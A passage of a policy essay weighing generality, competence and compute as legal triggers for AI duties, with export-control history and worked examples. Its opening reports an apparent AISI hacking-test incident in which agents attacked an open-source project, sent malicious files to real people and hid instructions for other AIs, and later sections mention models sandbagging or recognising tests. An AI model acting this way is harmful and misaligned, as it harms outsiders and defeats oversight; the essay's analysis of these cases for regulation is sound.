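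The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and hid instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One left public messages offering to collaborate and accounts that later agents found and used.

The figures below come from AISI, except those for the nine Mythos 5 runs, which come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

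| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The attack on the open-source project required programming, research into the maintainers, persuasion and a coherent, many-step plan. A program that could only write attack code could not have argued with the maintainer. Separate tests might have shown that the model had each skill, but not that it would combine them against a stranger, which even AISI did not expect.

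Breadth made this kind of attack possible, but the incident does not show that breadth made Mythos 5 attack people. The other five models were presumably general too, since AISI was testing frontier models, but none of them did anything similar in 44 runs. Something else must explain why Mythos 5 attempted it so much more often. There were also fewer than nine independent cases, because most of the actions in the nine runs belonged to one sustained line of activity.

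*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the model's motives in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results. Neither a measure of breadth nor a measure of competence would detect this failure to respect limits.

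The design of the test also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve without going beyond the task, and nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, takes the behaviour more seriously because agents from several developers have repeatedly used methods that their operators had not authorised. AISI's evidence partly supports Hobbhahn, since in some runs the agent attacked outsiders even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

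Hacking tests have also led to similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. The evidence that models combine skills dangerously therefore comes mostly from models that had been asked to break into systems.

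A single test can also reveal more than the premise implies. AISI set one task, which exposed the combination of skills because the agents could choose their own methods. Still, the challenge score would have recorded only whether an agent found the data. AISI discovered the attack because its security staff were watching the network.

### Starting before training

A developer chooses its data and training method before training begins. As Wang and colleagues explain, general models typically learn by predicting missing pieces of broad data, without being trained for any particular use. The developer's plans therefore show that it intends to build a general model, and the law could require it to secure its computers, document its data and prepare its tests before the model exists. Some duties, such as reducing risks through design, are of little use if they start after the model has been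 designed.

But developers' plans don't reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Boine and Rolnick distinguish a foundation model, which is designed for many tasks, from a general-purpose system, which can do many tasks whether or not anyone intended it to. They add that developers regularly discover abilities they did not expect. A duty based on plans would miss models that became general by accident and would cover failed attempts at a general model. Regulators could correct both errors by checking models again after training, but they would have lost the advantage of starting early with the models they had missed.

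Training compute is also known in advance and is easier to verify than an intention. A developer's plan does add information, since you can't tell a chatbot from a climate model by compute alone. But if duties depend on the stated plan, the developer has a reason to describe it narrowly, much as Sperry Rand's account of the ENIAC changed with its legal interests.

### Broad in scope, shallow in substance

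Wang and colleagues agree that general models differ in important ways from specialised ones, but they think generality makes a model a poor target for regulation. They start by arguing that specialised programs that screen job applicants, score borrowers and vet tenants all help somebody make a decision about a person. These programs raise the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability, so one set of rules can address them all.

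A general model has no single purpose. The same model might screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts and debug software. The stories may be unsuitable for children, the contracts may contain invented citations or reveal clients' secrets, and the software may have security flaws. A rule for the model itself has to cover all of these uses, so it must leave out the details that make each one risky.

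The remaining properties are mostly technical, such as the model's size or training compute. Lawmakers can measure these easily, but they are poor proxies for most of the harms. Wang and colleagues argue that this results in regulation that is "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Testing has the same problem. An evaluator of a hiring program knows which task to test and which inputs to expect, and another evaluator can repeat the test. A general model has no obvious task to test, so evaluators measure general abilities that may be poor predictors of how well the model does a real job. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm without knowing how people would use it.

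The history of the EU's AI Act partly supports this objection. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring every foundation model to have "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and several other qualities. Boine and Rolnick replied that nobody could make a general model predictable, because nobody can test every input in every context, and that performance and safety depend on how the model is used. The lower tier of the final Act, which covers all general-purpose models, mainly requires paperwork.

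Boine and Rolnick thought developers should adapt to the law, rather than the law to developers, and did not conclude that lawmakers should stop regulating general models. They proposed that developers publish their "hand patches", fixes that block one harmful prompt without correcting the underlying weakness. They also wanted a public incident database where victims could report harm, and a way for AI workers to report risky systems to regulators.

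These proposals partly answer Wang and colleagues. Duties to report incidents and to protect a model from theft don't require all of the model's uses to have the same purpose. The objection is much stronger against rules that set standards for a general model's performance or fairness.

Wang and colleagues make three proposals. The first is that regulators should usually target applications and their consequences, whatever technology produces them.

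They would also allow rules based on a model's technical properties, but only as a last resort, when three conditions hold: rules about consequences are impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They compare catastrophic risks from general models to nuclear accidents, where governments intervene before the damage occurs. This concession narrows the disagreement considerably, because most frontier AI laws are about catastrophic risks.

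Their last proposal is to look for barriers along the whole "risk chain", the steps from an intention to a harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to turn an idea into genetic data, turn the data into a live organism, and then grow, test and spread it. Governments can screen orders for biological materials, license researchers and secure laboratories. Regulators should work out which of these barriers existing laws depend on, and whether AI weakens them by helping people skip steps, find substitutes for controlled materials, or work faster and more cheaply.

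This approach is sensible for biology, where an attacker needs physical materials however good the model is. It is less promising for cyberattacks, which may involve no physical step. In the AISI incident, one careful maintainer was the main barrier between the malicious code and the project's users. AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

### A weak general model

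Suppose a university releases a small language model that can attempt almost any written task but does most of them badly. Nobody can list its uses, and the university can examine it before release and knew from the start that it would be general. So three of the four premises apply to this model as fully as to a frontier model.

The exception is the premise about combining skills, because a plan with many steps fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes a ten-step plan about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while a model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes it about 0.6% of the time. Breadth gives the weaker model all the skills needed for an attack like the one on the open-source project, but it would rarely complete the attack.

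So only one premise gives a reason to expect serious danger, and it depends on competence as well as breadth. The others explain why the danger would be hard to foresee and who should look for it.

A defender of generality could point out that weak models do harm through their mistakes, as the invented court cases show. Customers may also improve a weak model by fine-tuning it. These points support modest duties, such as documenting the model's limits and checking it briefly before release, but they would hardly justify making a university pay for the security and testing that a frontier model needs.

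### A developer that removes a few skills

A generality trigger gives developers a reason to make their models less general, or at least look less general. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how companies reshape products to escape a legal category. Chrysler, for example, designed its 2001 "mini-cruiser" to count as a light truck, which made it subject to less demanding environmental rules.

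The easiest way to narrow a model is to restrict its uses in the documentation. In May 2022, governments negotiating the AI Act proposed extending many of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, unless the provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers would have just added the exclusion. The Act's final definition closes this loophole because it does not depend on how the developer markets the model.

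A developer could instead remove some of the model's abilities. Whether this works depends on how the law measures breadth. Suppose a model scores 5 in each of the four domains that Burden and colleagues use, and a law covers models that score at least 4 in every domain. Lowering one score to 3.9 would be enough to avoid the law. If the law instead required an average of at least 4, the model would still be covered, with an average of about 4.7, and the developer would have to lower that score below 1 to avoid the law. If the law required a score of at least 4 in any three of the four domains, the developer would have to lower two scores below 4.

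Under a looser test, such as the EU's "wide range of distinct tasks", removing a few skills should not change whether a model counts as general. A model that can do a thousand kinds of task would still be general if it lost twenty of them. To take the model outside the definition, the developer would have to remove so many skills that most customers would no longer want it.

The bigger problem is that a generality trigger does not distinguish harmless skills from dangerous ones. A developer that removed translation, poetry and image description might escape the law while its model remained excellent at hacking. Another developer might remove all knowledge of hacking and dangerous viruses from its model, making it safer, and still owe every duty because the model remained broad.

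Avoidance can even leave the public worse off. EU law on genetically modified crops targets those altered by recombinant DNA technology, which combines genetic material directly. Seed producers responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

A developer could also divide a general model into several specialists and connect them with ordinary software. *Red Teaming AI Policy* discusses a similar trick, in which companies add layers of conventional software to an AI system so that they can argue it is no longer AI. If regulators assessed each specialist separately, none might count as general, although together they could plan, write code and persuade people. To prevent this, the law would have to require regulators to measure the breadth of the whole product.

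Finally, users may be able to restore a missing skill with a little more training. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* suggests judging how much a modification has changed a model either by comparing its abilities or answers before and after, or by using proxies such as the amount of computation and data involved. Regulators could use the same methods on a model that a developer had narrowed. If a little more training restored the lost skills, regulators could reasonably treat the model as if it had never lost them.

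## The argument for triggering duties by competence

A developer cannot escape a competence trigger by removing translation and poetry from its model. It has to remove the hazardous skill itself, which makes the model safer. Supporters of a competence trigger count this as an advantage over generality, and they argue as follows:

1. A model has to do some dangerous task well to cause severe harm, so competence is closer to the harm than breadth is.
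2. A competence trigger covers narrow systems that are dangerous and leaves out broad ones that are not.
3. Duties can increase as models become more dangerous.
4. Tests can establish competence well enough to support a legal duty.

Most of the difficulty is in the testing.

### Skill and harm

A model that helps someone make a nerve agent has to get the chemistry right, and the harm to victims is the same whether or not it can also do unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

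One objection is that incompetence does harm too. In commentaries for Aspen Digital on legal definitions of AI, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues point out that the word "competently" in the EU AI Act implies that only competent models pose risks worth regulating. They add that incompetence is often the reason for regulating people. Governments license surgeons, for example, because incompetent ones can kill patients.

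An incompetent model does severe damage mainly when somebody puts it in charge of something important, such as a power grid, and a rule about power grids can forbid that. A competent model can help with weapons without being put in charge of anything. The premise that severe harm requires competence is therefore much stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents.

Competence by itself also doesn't make harm likely. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked outsiders, while five other frontier models never did.

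### Dangerous narrow systems and harmless broad ones

A trigger based on skill at breaking into networks would cover a narrow hacking program that most current laws miss, and would exempt a university's small, weak chatbot. However, someone has to test the chatbot to show that it is harmless. If every developer had to pay for a full set of tests, the trigger would do very little to reduce the burden on developers of harmless models.

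Raman and colleagues recommend testing every model on a cheap public benchmark, then red-teaming only the high scorers. In red-teaming, experts spend much longer trying to draw out dangerous abilities. Suppose there are 200 models a year, the benchmark costs $5,000 per model and red-teaming costs $500,000 per model. Red-teaming all of them would cost $100 million. If only ten models scored high enough to be red-teamed, the total cost, including the benchmark, would be $6 million.

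Raman and colleagues warn that testing models one at a time can also understate the risk when models work together, since a chatbot that cannot design a toxin might still operate a specialised tool that can. Evaluators can give the chatbot the tools that attackers have now, but not the ones that come out next year.

### Duties that increase with danger

A model can become much more dangerous without becoming more general, so generality is a poor guide to how strict the duties should be. Duties triggered by competence can increase in steps, with stronger safeguards at each step, as in AI companies' own capability thresholds.

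The right level for each step also depends on how the developer releases the model. Raman and colleagues suggest a limit perhaps halfway to human expert level for downloadable models, because a company can't withdraw them.

Deciding where the steps should go is harder. A rise from 40 to 60 on a test might make no difference to an attacker, while a rise from 60 to 65 removes the last obstacle. Nobody has much evidence about this, so regulators would have to rely on experts' guesses and revise them.

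### Finding out too late

Developers generally can't measure a model's abilities until they have trained it. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, this makes development hard to regulate by capability, though a law can still impose duties between training and release.

Many duties can wait until a model has users. A filter that blocks dangerous requests, for example, serves no purpose before then. Security duties need to start earlier, because a thief can copy a model as soon as it exists, and the developer's own staff may use it for months before the public does.

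The usual reply is that developers can test a model during training. They routinely save copies of it, and if the copies' scores on a test of a dangerous skill climb from 20 to 30 to 40, developers have warning well before the score reaches 60. This works if ability grows steadily, but less well if a skill appears suddenly between two tests or if most of the gain comes from reinforcement learning near the end. A partly trained model may also be bad at following instructions, which makes its skills harder to bring out.

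Testing during training can give a developer time to improve its security, but it can't justify a duty that has to begin before training.

### Choosing the tests

Executive Order 14110 referred to "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks. Evaluators can't establish high performance as objectively as they can the number of operations in a training run, because somebody has to decide which tasks count, which tests represent them and what score is high.

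Raman and colleagues think a threshold should be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer. But if a legislature wrote particular tests into a statute, they would be out of date within a year or two. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests that a statute should describe the ability in general terms and leave detailed criteria to regulations, which an agency can change more easily.

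In the United States, this arrangement has become riskier. In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted "small electric motor", a term in an energy-efficiency law, to mean a motor of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors of more than 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's reading as reasonable. The Supreme Court has since ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a judge would now decide which definition of "small" was better.

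If a court can overrule engineers on the size of a motor, it could also overrule an agency on what makes a model dangerously good at biology. Congress can avoid most of this problem by explicitly authorising an agency to define the term.

Slow rulemaking is another difficulty. A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and answer public comments, which takes several months to several years. Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China.

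### Scoring low

Under a competence trigger, a developer that tests its model badly saves money on testing and may also avoid the duties. Lenhart and colleagues suggest that some firms may underestimate their models or test them inadequately, to avoid regulation or for other reasons.

The rule for interpreting results can reduce this incentive. Raman and colleagues describe two options for a trial of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. One requires the developer to show that the average estimate of the help is below the limit, and the other requires the upper end of the plausible range to be below it.

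Suppose 20% of people succeed at the task without the model, 30% succeed with it, and the legal limit is an increase of 15 percentage points.

| People in each group | Estimated increase | Plausible range (95%) | If the average counts | If the upper end counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10 points | −7 to 27 | Not covered | Covered |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 6 to 14 | Not covered | Not covered |

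Judging a model by the upper end of the plausible range counts uncertainty against the developer, which gives it a reason to pay for a larger trial. If the average were used instead, a small, cheap trial would be enough for the developer. The upper end is a demanding standard, however. In the laboratory trial with novices, the plausible range for how much mid-2025 models multiplied success at a typical task ran up to 2.62, so those models would have passed only if the limit had been above 2.62.

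Neither option helps if the developer deliberately makes its model perform poorly in tests, because a large trial of a badly prompted model gives a precise but wrong result. The main remedy is to use outside evaluators, who have no stake in a low score and can choose their own methods. They still need the developer to give them the model without its safeguards and enough time to use it. A law could add a penalty, for example by making the developer pay for a full retest if someone demonstrates, after release, an ability that the developer's own tests missed.

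A safety margin also helps, because a dangerous model can then score somewhat below its true ability and still exceed the legal limit. But some models recognise tests and behave differently in them, and neither an honest evaluator nor a fixed margin fully solves that problem.

### Dangers that nobody tests for

A competence trigger works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test. Adding a safety margin doesn't solve this, because lowering the pass mark on a hacking test doesn't help detect a danger unrelated to hacking. Raman and colleagues recommend extensive open-ended red-teaming, in which experts look for problems without a fixed list. This will find some unexpected abilities, but a regulator can't set a pass mark for it in advance.

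*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a different approach, an "epistemic element," under which the law would cover a model because regulators do not yet understand it. The law would stop covering the model once regulators were familiar with its abilities and risks. US chemicals law already works in a similar way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the country, and a company needs permission to make anything not on it.

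A competence trigger is hard to apply to an unfamiliar model before anyone has studied it. The paper concludes that a regulator would probably need either a proxy for unknown abilities or the power to classify models through a set procedure. The obvious proxies are breadth and compute. A broad model has more abilities that nobody has examined, and a model trained with more compute than any before it is more likely to have new ones. The difficulty of judging unstudied models is the best reason not to rely on competence alone, and defenders of a competence trigger have no good answer to it based only on tests for known dangers.

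### Compute as an early warning

Regulators can use training compute to decide which models to test before the models are trained. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares it with two other technical proxies, the number of parameters and the size of the training data. Compute is often considered the best of the three, partly because it correlates most closely with performance and is hard to manipulate.

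Lenhart and colleagues are more critical of compute thresholds because developers can improve a model through better data, optimisation or architecture without using more compute. A threshold may also encourage developers to keep their compute just below it instead of making their models safer.

Efficiency gains can make a fixed threshold obsolete quickly. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year:

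| Year | Compute needed for the same ability |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2027 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

By 2027, a law that still set its training compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations would not cover a model as capable as those it was meant to cover but trained with 1/27 of that compute. To keep covering such models, the regulator would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

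Computation used after training causes a different problem. Users can often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer or try again, but this doesn't change the model's training total. The regulator couldn't simply add this computation to the total, because users decide how much to use, and only after release.

These are good reasons not to treat a low compute figure as evidence of safety. They matter less if crossing the threshold only requires the developer to run some tests. A false alarm then costs no more than running a benchmark, so the regulator can set the threshold low and catch more of the efficient models. Small specialised systems would still fall below it, as they do with any compute threshold high enough to be practical.

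### Export limits on fast computers

In the 1990s the United States required licences to export computers above a performance threshold to many countries, because buyers could use them to simulate nuclear explosions or design other weapons. It measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

MTOPS measured competence only loosely. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, noted in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher rating meant greater raw speed but not necessarily better performance on a particular application. MTOPS was therefore more like a compute threshold for AI than a test of hazardous skill.

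*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives the limits up to 2002. From 1996, the figures are for countries such as China and Russia. Until August 2000, military buyers in those countries faced lower limits than the civilian limits shown here.

| Date | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
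| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), a new measure |
| 2016 | 12.5 WT |
| 2017 | 16 WT |
| 2023 | 70 WT |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in the first ten years, doubling about once a year. It tripled in less than five months between August 2000 and January 2001.

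Officials mostly based the limits on what the market offered. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 was the rating of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

They paid much less attention to what buyers could do with the machines. A 1998 law required the President to report on all the potential military uses of computers below any new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the report for August 2000 addressed only 22 of 172 known military applications. The limit had also become a poor guide to the danger. The F-22 fighter's designers used a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and by 2004 most new desktop computers were at least six times as fast.

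Buyers could also get around the limit by linking ordinary computers. GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. An AI rule that assesses one model at a time might have the same weakness if several models working together can do things that none of them can do alone.

#### Why the government replaced the measure

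A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. GAO called the metric outdated and invalid in 2000. The government replaced it in April 2006, more than ten years after the 1995 study.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the bureau replaced its old formula. The old formula did not adequately distinguish clusters of cheap processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more useful for national security. It also counted short operations that ordinary chips perform for sound and video, which could make a machine look twice as good at scientific work as it was.

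The new formula counts only high-precision arithmetic, which it weights at 0.9 on vector processors and 0.3 on others. At two trillion such operations a second, a vector machine scores 1.8 WT and any other machine scores 0.6, so with a limit of 0.75 only the vector machine needed a licence. Officials had considered more rigorous formulas that included memory and the connections between processors, but rejected them because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. AI regulators face a similar choice, since the most informative tests need the most access to a developer's model.

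Even with a better measure, the limit had to be raised at least seven times in twelve years. Notices from the Bureau of Industry and Security record increases in 2011, 2012 and 2014. The Bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) then raised the limit from 8 to 12.5, and it rose to 16 a year later, according to WorldECR (2017). It had reached 29 by the time *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70 to leave room for "a few years' growth".

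#### What the precedent suggests for AI

Any fixed AI threshold will probably need frequent revision too, but not always upwards. As companies train larger models, more of them will cross 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers will ask for a higher threshold. But more efficient training also makes models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. A regulator that followed the market, as the export officials did, might raise the threshold just as smaller models were becoming dangerous.

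Wide availability was a sensible reason to relax the export limits, because refusing to sell China a computer achieves little if China can buy it elsewhere. It is a weaker reason to relax safety duties. If ten companies offer models that can help with a cyberattack, safeguards on all ten still make attacks harder, unless an equally good model is free to download without safeguards.

The measure may also have to change, and a law can make that difficult. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls because there was no longer a meaningful standard for them, but the 1998 law obliged him to keep them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that if Congress authorises an agency only to update a compute figure, the agency may likewise have no power to replace compute with a better measure.

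## Rules that combine the two

A trigger based on breadth misses narrow hacking programs, and a trigger based on competence misses dangers that nobody has thought to test for. A law can use both properties to fill these gaps. It can require both, accept either, use a simple filter to decide which models take a more demanding test, or attach different duties to different triggers.

Six hypothetical models show how the results differ. Breadth is the number of domains, out of ten, in which a model passes a basic test. The hazard score, out of 100, is the model's measured skill at the most dangerous thing it can do. A model counts as dangerous if its true hazard level is at least 60.

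| Model | Breadth | Hazard score | Dangerous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | 9 | 80 | Yes |
| Small general model | 8 | 20 | No |
| Biology model | 1 | 75 | Yes |
| Chess program | 1 | 0 | No |
| Underestimated general model | 8 | 45, but its true level is 65 | Yes |
| Flaw-finding tool | 2 | 65 | Yes |

Suppose the law sets its limits at 7 for breadth and 60 for the hazard score. The last column below replaces the one small general model with 100 of them.

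| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 4 | False alarms | False alarms with 100 small general models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth alone | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Competence alone | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both required | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either sufficient | 4 | 1 | 100 |

These counts illustrate how the rules work, not how common each kind of model is. A rule that covers any model with either generality or competence looks excellent with six models, but if there were 100 small general models, it would cover 104 models to catch four dangerous ones.

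### Requiring both properties

A rule that requires both generality and competence misses every model that either test alone would miss. In the example, it misses the biology model and the flaw-finding tool because they are narrow, and the underestimated model because its hazard score is too low. The main definition in Executive Order 14110 required both breadth and hazardous competence.

Requiring both generality and competence makes sense for very intrusive duties, such as getting government approval before release, because a false alarm then imposes a heavy burden. It also makes sense for harms that need both properties, such as the attack on an open-source project in the UK AI Security Institute's test, which took persuasion as well as programming.

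Evaluators can save money by measuring breadth first and testing only the broad models for hazards. But the developer of a broad model won't know whether it owes the duty until somebody has tested the trained model for hazards. A developer can also avoid the duty by failing either test, for example by splitting its model into specialists or by running weak hazard tests.

### Accepting either property

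If either generality or competence is enough to trigger obligations, a developer avoids them only if its model meets neither test. A developer that plans to build a general model also knows before training that the law will cover the model.

An earlier version of California's SB 1047 joined its criteria with "or", and the final version used "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that "or" guarded against covering too few models, while "and" guarded against covering too many.

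Suppose two tests each flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires both flags would cover 81% of the dangerous models and 1% of the harmless ones, while a rule that accepts either flag would cover 99% and 19%. If 10 models out of 1,000 are dangerous, the first rule would miss about two of them and cover about ten harmless models, while the second would miss almost none but cover about 188 harmless models.

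An "either" rule also requires more testing than it seems to, because a narrow model is exempt only if its hazard score is low, so in principle somebody has to test even a chess program. A regulator would probably exempt whole categories instead, such as board games, and risk occasionally missing a hazardous model.

### A cheap filter before an expensive test

The usual proposal is to filter models by training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute to decide which models need a closer look, and capability tests to decide which safeguards they need. The reasoning is that compute is a crude measure and should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying the regulator, while capability tests are a better measure and can justify more demanding ones. The developer of a large model might have to secure it from the start of training, but could relax that security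 if tests later showed that the model was safe enough.

Regulators in other fields already use thresholds to decide which risks need closer study. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and studies the ecological risk in detail only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the systemic risks they create.

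A compute filter takes little effort to apply and exempts most small developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million in computing alone.

However, a filter followed by a test is the same as requiring both, because a model that doesn't exceed the filter is never tested. In the example, suppose only the frontier model and the underestimated model used enough compute to exceed the filter. Evaluators would have two models to test, but a hazard limit of 60 would catch only one of them. Lowering the filter to include narrow tools is difficult because specialised biology tools generally take about a hundred times less compute to train than general models, so a filter low enough for them would cover a great many developers.

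A compute filter can miss general models too. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini. In 2024 this small reasoning model could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to have covered it.

Compute is also getting harder to count. A regulator has to decide whether to include the compute another model used to generate training data, or the extra compute used when a run fails and restarts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some counting rules in earlier proposals, such as excluding repeated computations and abandoned branches of training, would let developers avoid oversight of substantial parts of their work.

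The filter worked better when companies made progress mainly by scaling up pre-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling took so many scarce chips and so much energy that regulators could track which companies were doing it and roughly predict how capable the resulting models would be. They can predict much less if progress comes from methods that use little compute.

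A short test of hazardous skills, like the inexpensive benchmark that Raman and colleagues recommend, is a better filter for narrow models. Suppose every model takes this test, and any model that scores at least 40 goes on to thorough testing. The small general models and the chess program drop out, and the four dangerous models go on. If thorough testing reveals the underestimated model's true level of 65, the rule catches all four with no false alarms, however many small general models there are. If thorough testing scores that model at 45 again, the rule catches three.

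*Training Compute Thresholds* notes that easy tests may also be easy to game. A short test also can't identify a model before training, as a compute filter can. A law could use both, with the compute filter to determine who must prepare early and the short test to determine which finished models need a closer look.

### Different duties for different triggers

A law can use different triggers for different duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises policymakers to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. For example, a rule meant to protect start-ups could depend on the size of the business, while a rule against misuse could depend on tests for abilities that people might misuse.

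Applied to breadth and hazardous competence, this advice leads to a division like the one below.

| Duty | Trigger | Who measures it | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation | Breadth | The developer, with checks by the regulator | From its plans before training, then again afterwards |
| Open-ended testing | Breadth | The developer, with checks by the regulator | From its plans before training, then again afterwards |
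| Security against theft | Hazardous competence | The developer and outside evaluators | During training and after it |
| Limits on release | Hazardous competence | Outside evaluators | Before release |

Breadth is a good trigger for documentation and open-ended testing because nobody can foresee all of a general model's uses or abilities.

Security and limits on release are expensive, and they prevent serious harm only if the model can do something dangerous. During training, the amount of compute used could provisionally trigger security requirements.

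Developers can limit a model's release to some customers instead of withholding it from everyone. Toh and Jain observe that companies' safety frameworks contain a lot about what developers must do as models become more capable, but little about who may use those capabilities. They propose also using the frameworks' thresholds and tests to decide which customers get access.

A published trigger would also make these limits more predictable, because developers would know which test results would delay a release and could prepare for them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 proposal from the advocacy group ARI, says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

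In the example, all four duties would apply to the frontier model. Only documentation and open-ended testing would be required for the small general model, and only security and limits on release for the biology model and the flaw-finding tool. At first, only the lighter duties would apply to the underestimated model, but open-ended testing might reveal its true hazard level, which would trigger the heavier duties.

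Matching the duties to the triggers covers the same models as accepting either property, but costs much less. Suppose the lighter duties cost $20,000 per model and the heavier ones $2 million. With 100 small general models, a law that imposed every duty on every covered model would cost developers about $210 million. Matching the duties to the triggers would cost them about $8 million, or $10 million if testing identified the underestimated model.

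### Cost and complexity

Those savings depend on cheap open-ended testing, but $20,000 would pay for only a few days of it, which might not be enough to find an ability that the ordinary tests had missed. At the $500,000 per model assumed earlier, red-teaming all 102 broad models would cost another $51 million. A sensible compromise is to test models longer when their hazard scores are close to the limit, so that a model scoring 45 gets much more testing than one scoring 20.

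A more serious problem is that the developer of the biology model might never discover its score of 75. The model is narrow, so the law wouldn't require open-ended testing, and the developer would have little reason to test voluntarily. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law triggered by dangerous properties gives developers an incentive not to investigate or disclose those properties.

The law therefore needs to require at least a short hazard test for some narrow models, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences or built to find software flaws. But legislators might leave out a field, as Executive Order 14110 did when it set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences but not for models built for hacking.

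Developers may also wrongly decide that the law doesn't cover them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI policy in New York as evidence that a rule can fail when companies alone decide whether it covers them. A rule with several triggers gives developers more chances to make this error, so outsiders need to be able to check their decisions.

Complexity grows quickly as legislators add triggers. Two yes-or-no triggers create four possible combinations of duties, and four triggers create sixteen. Each trigger needs a definition that parties may dispute in court and a threshold that somebody has to update. If states write their own versions, a developer might owe a duty for the same model in one state but not in another. A university might need a lawyer to work out its duties, even if it only has to publish a short document.

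These are good reasons to stop at two or three triggers, but not to go back to one. A single trigger makes the law shorter, but legislators then have to impose either heavy duties on harmless models or only light duties on dangerous ones.

### Counting three properties

In 2025 the physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a scheme that adds a third property, autonomy. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out complex, many-step tasks in the real world without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, including tasks nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

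The duties increase with the number of properties in which a system is strong.

| Strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| Two | Register with the national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
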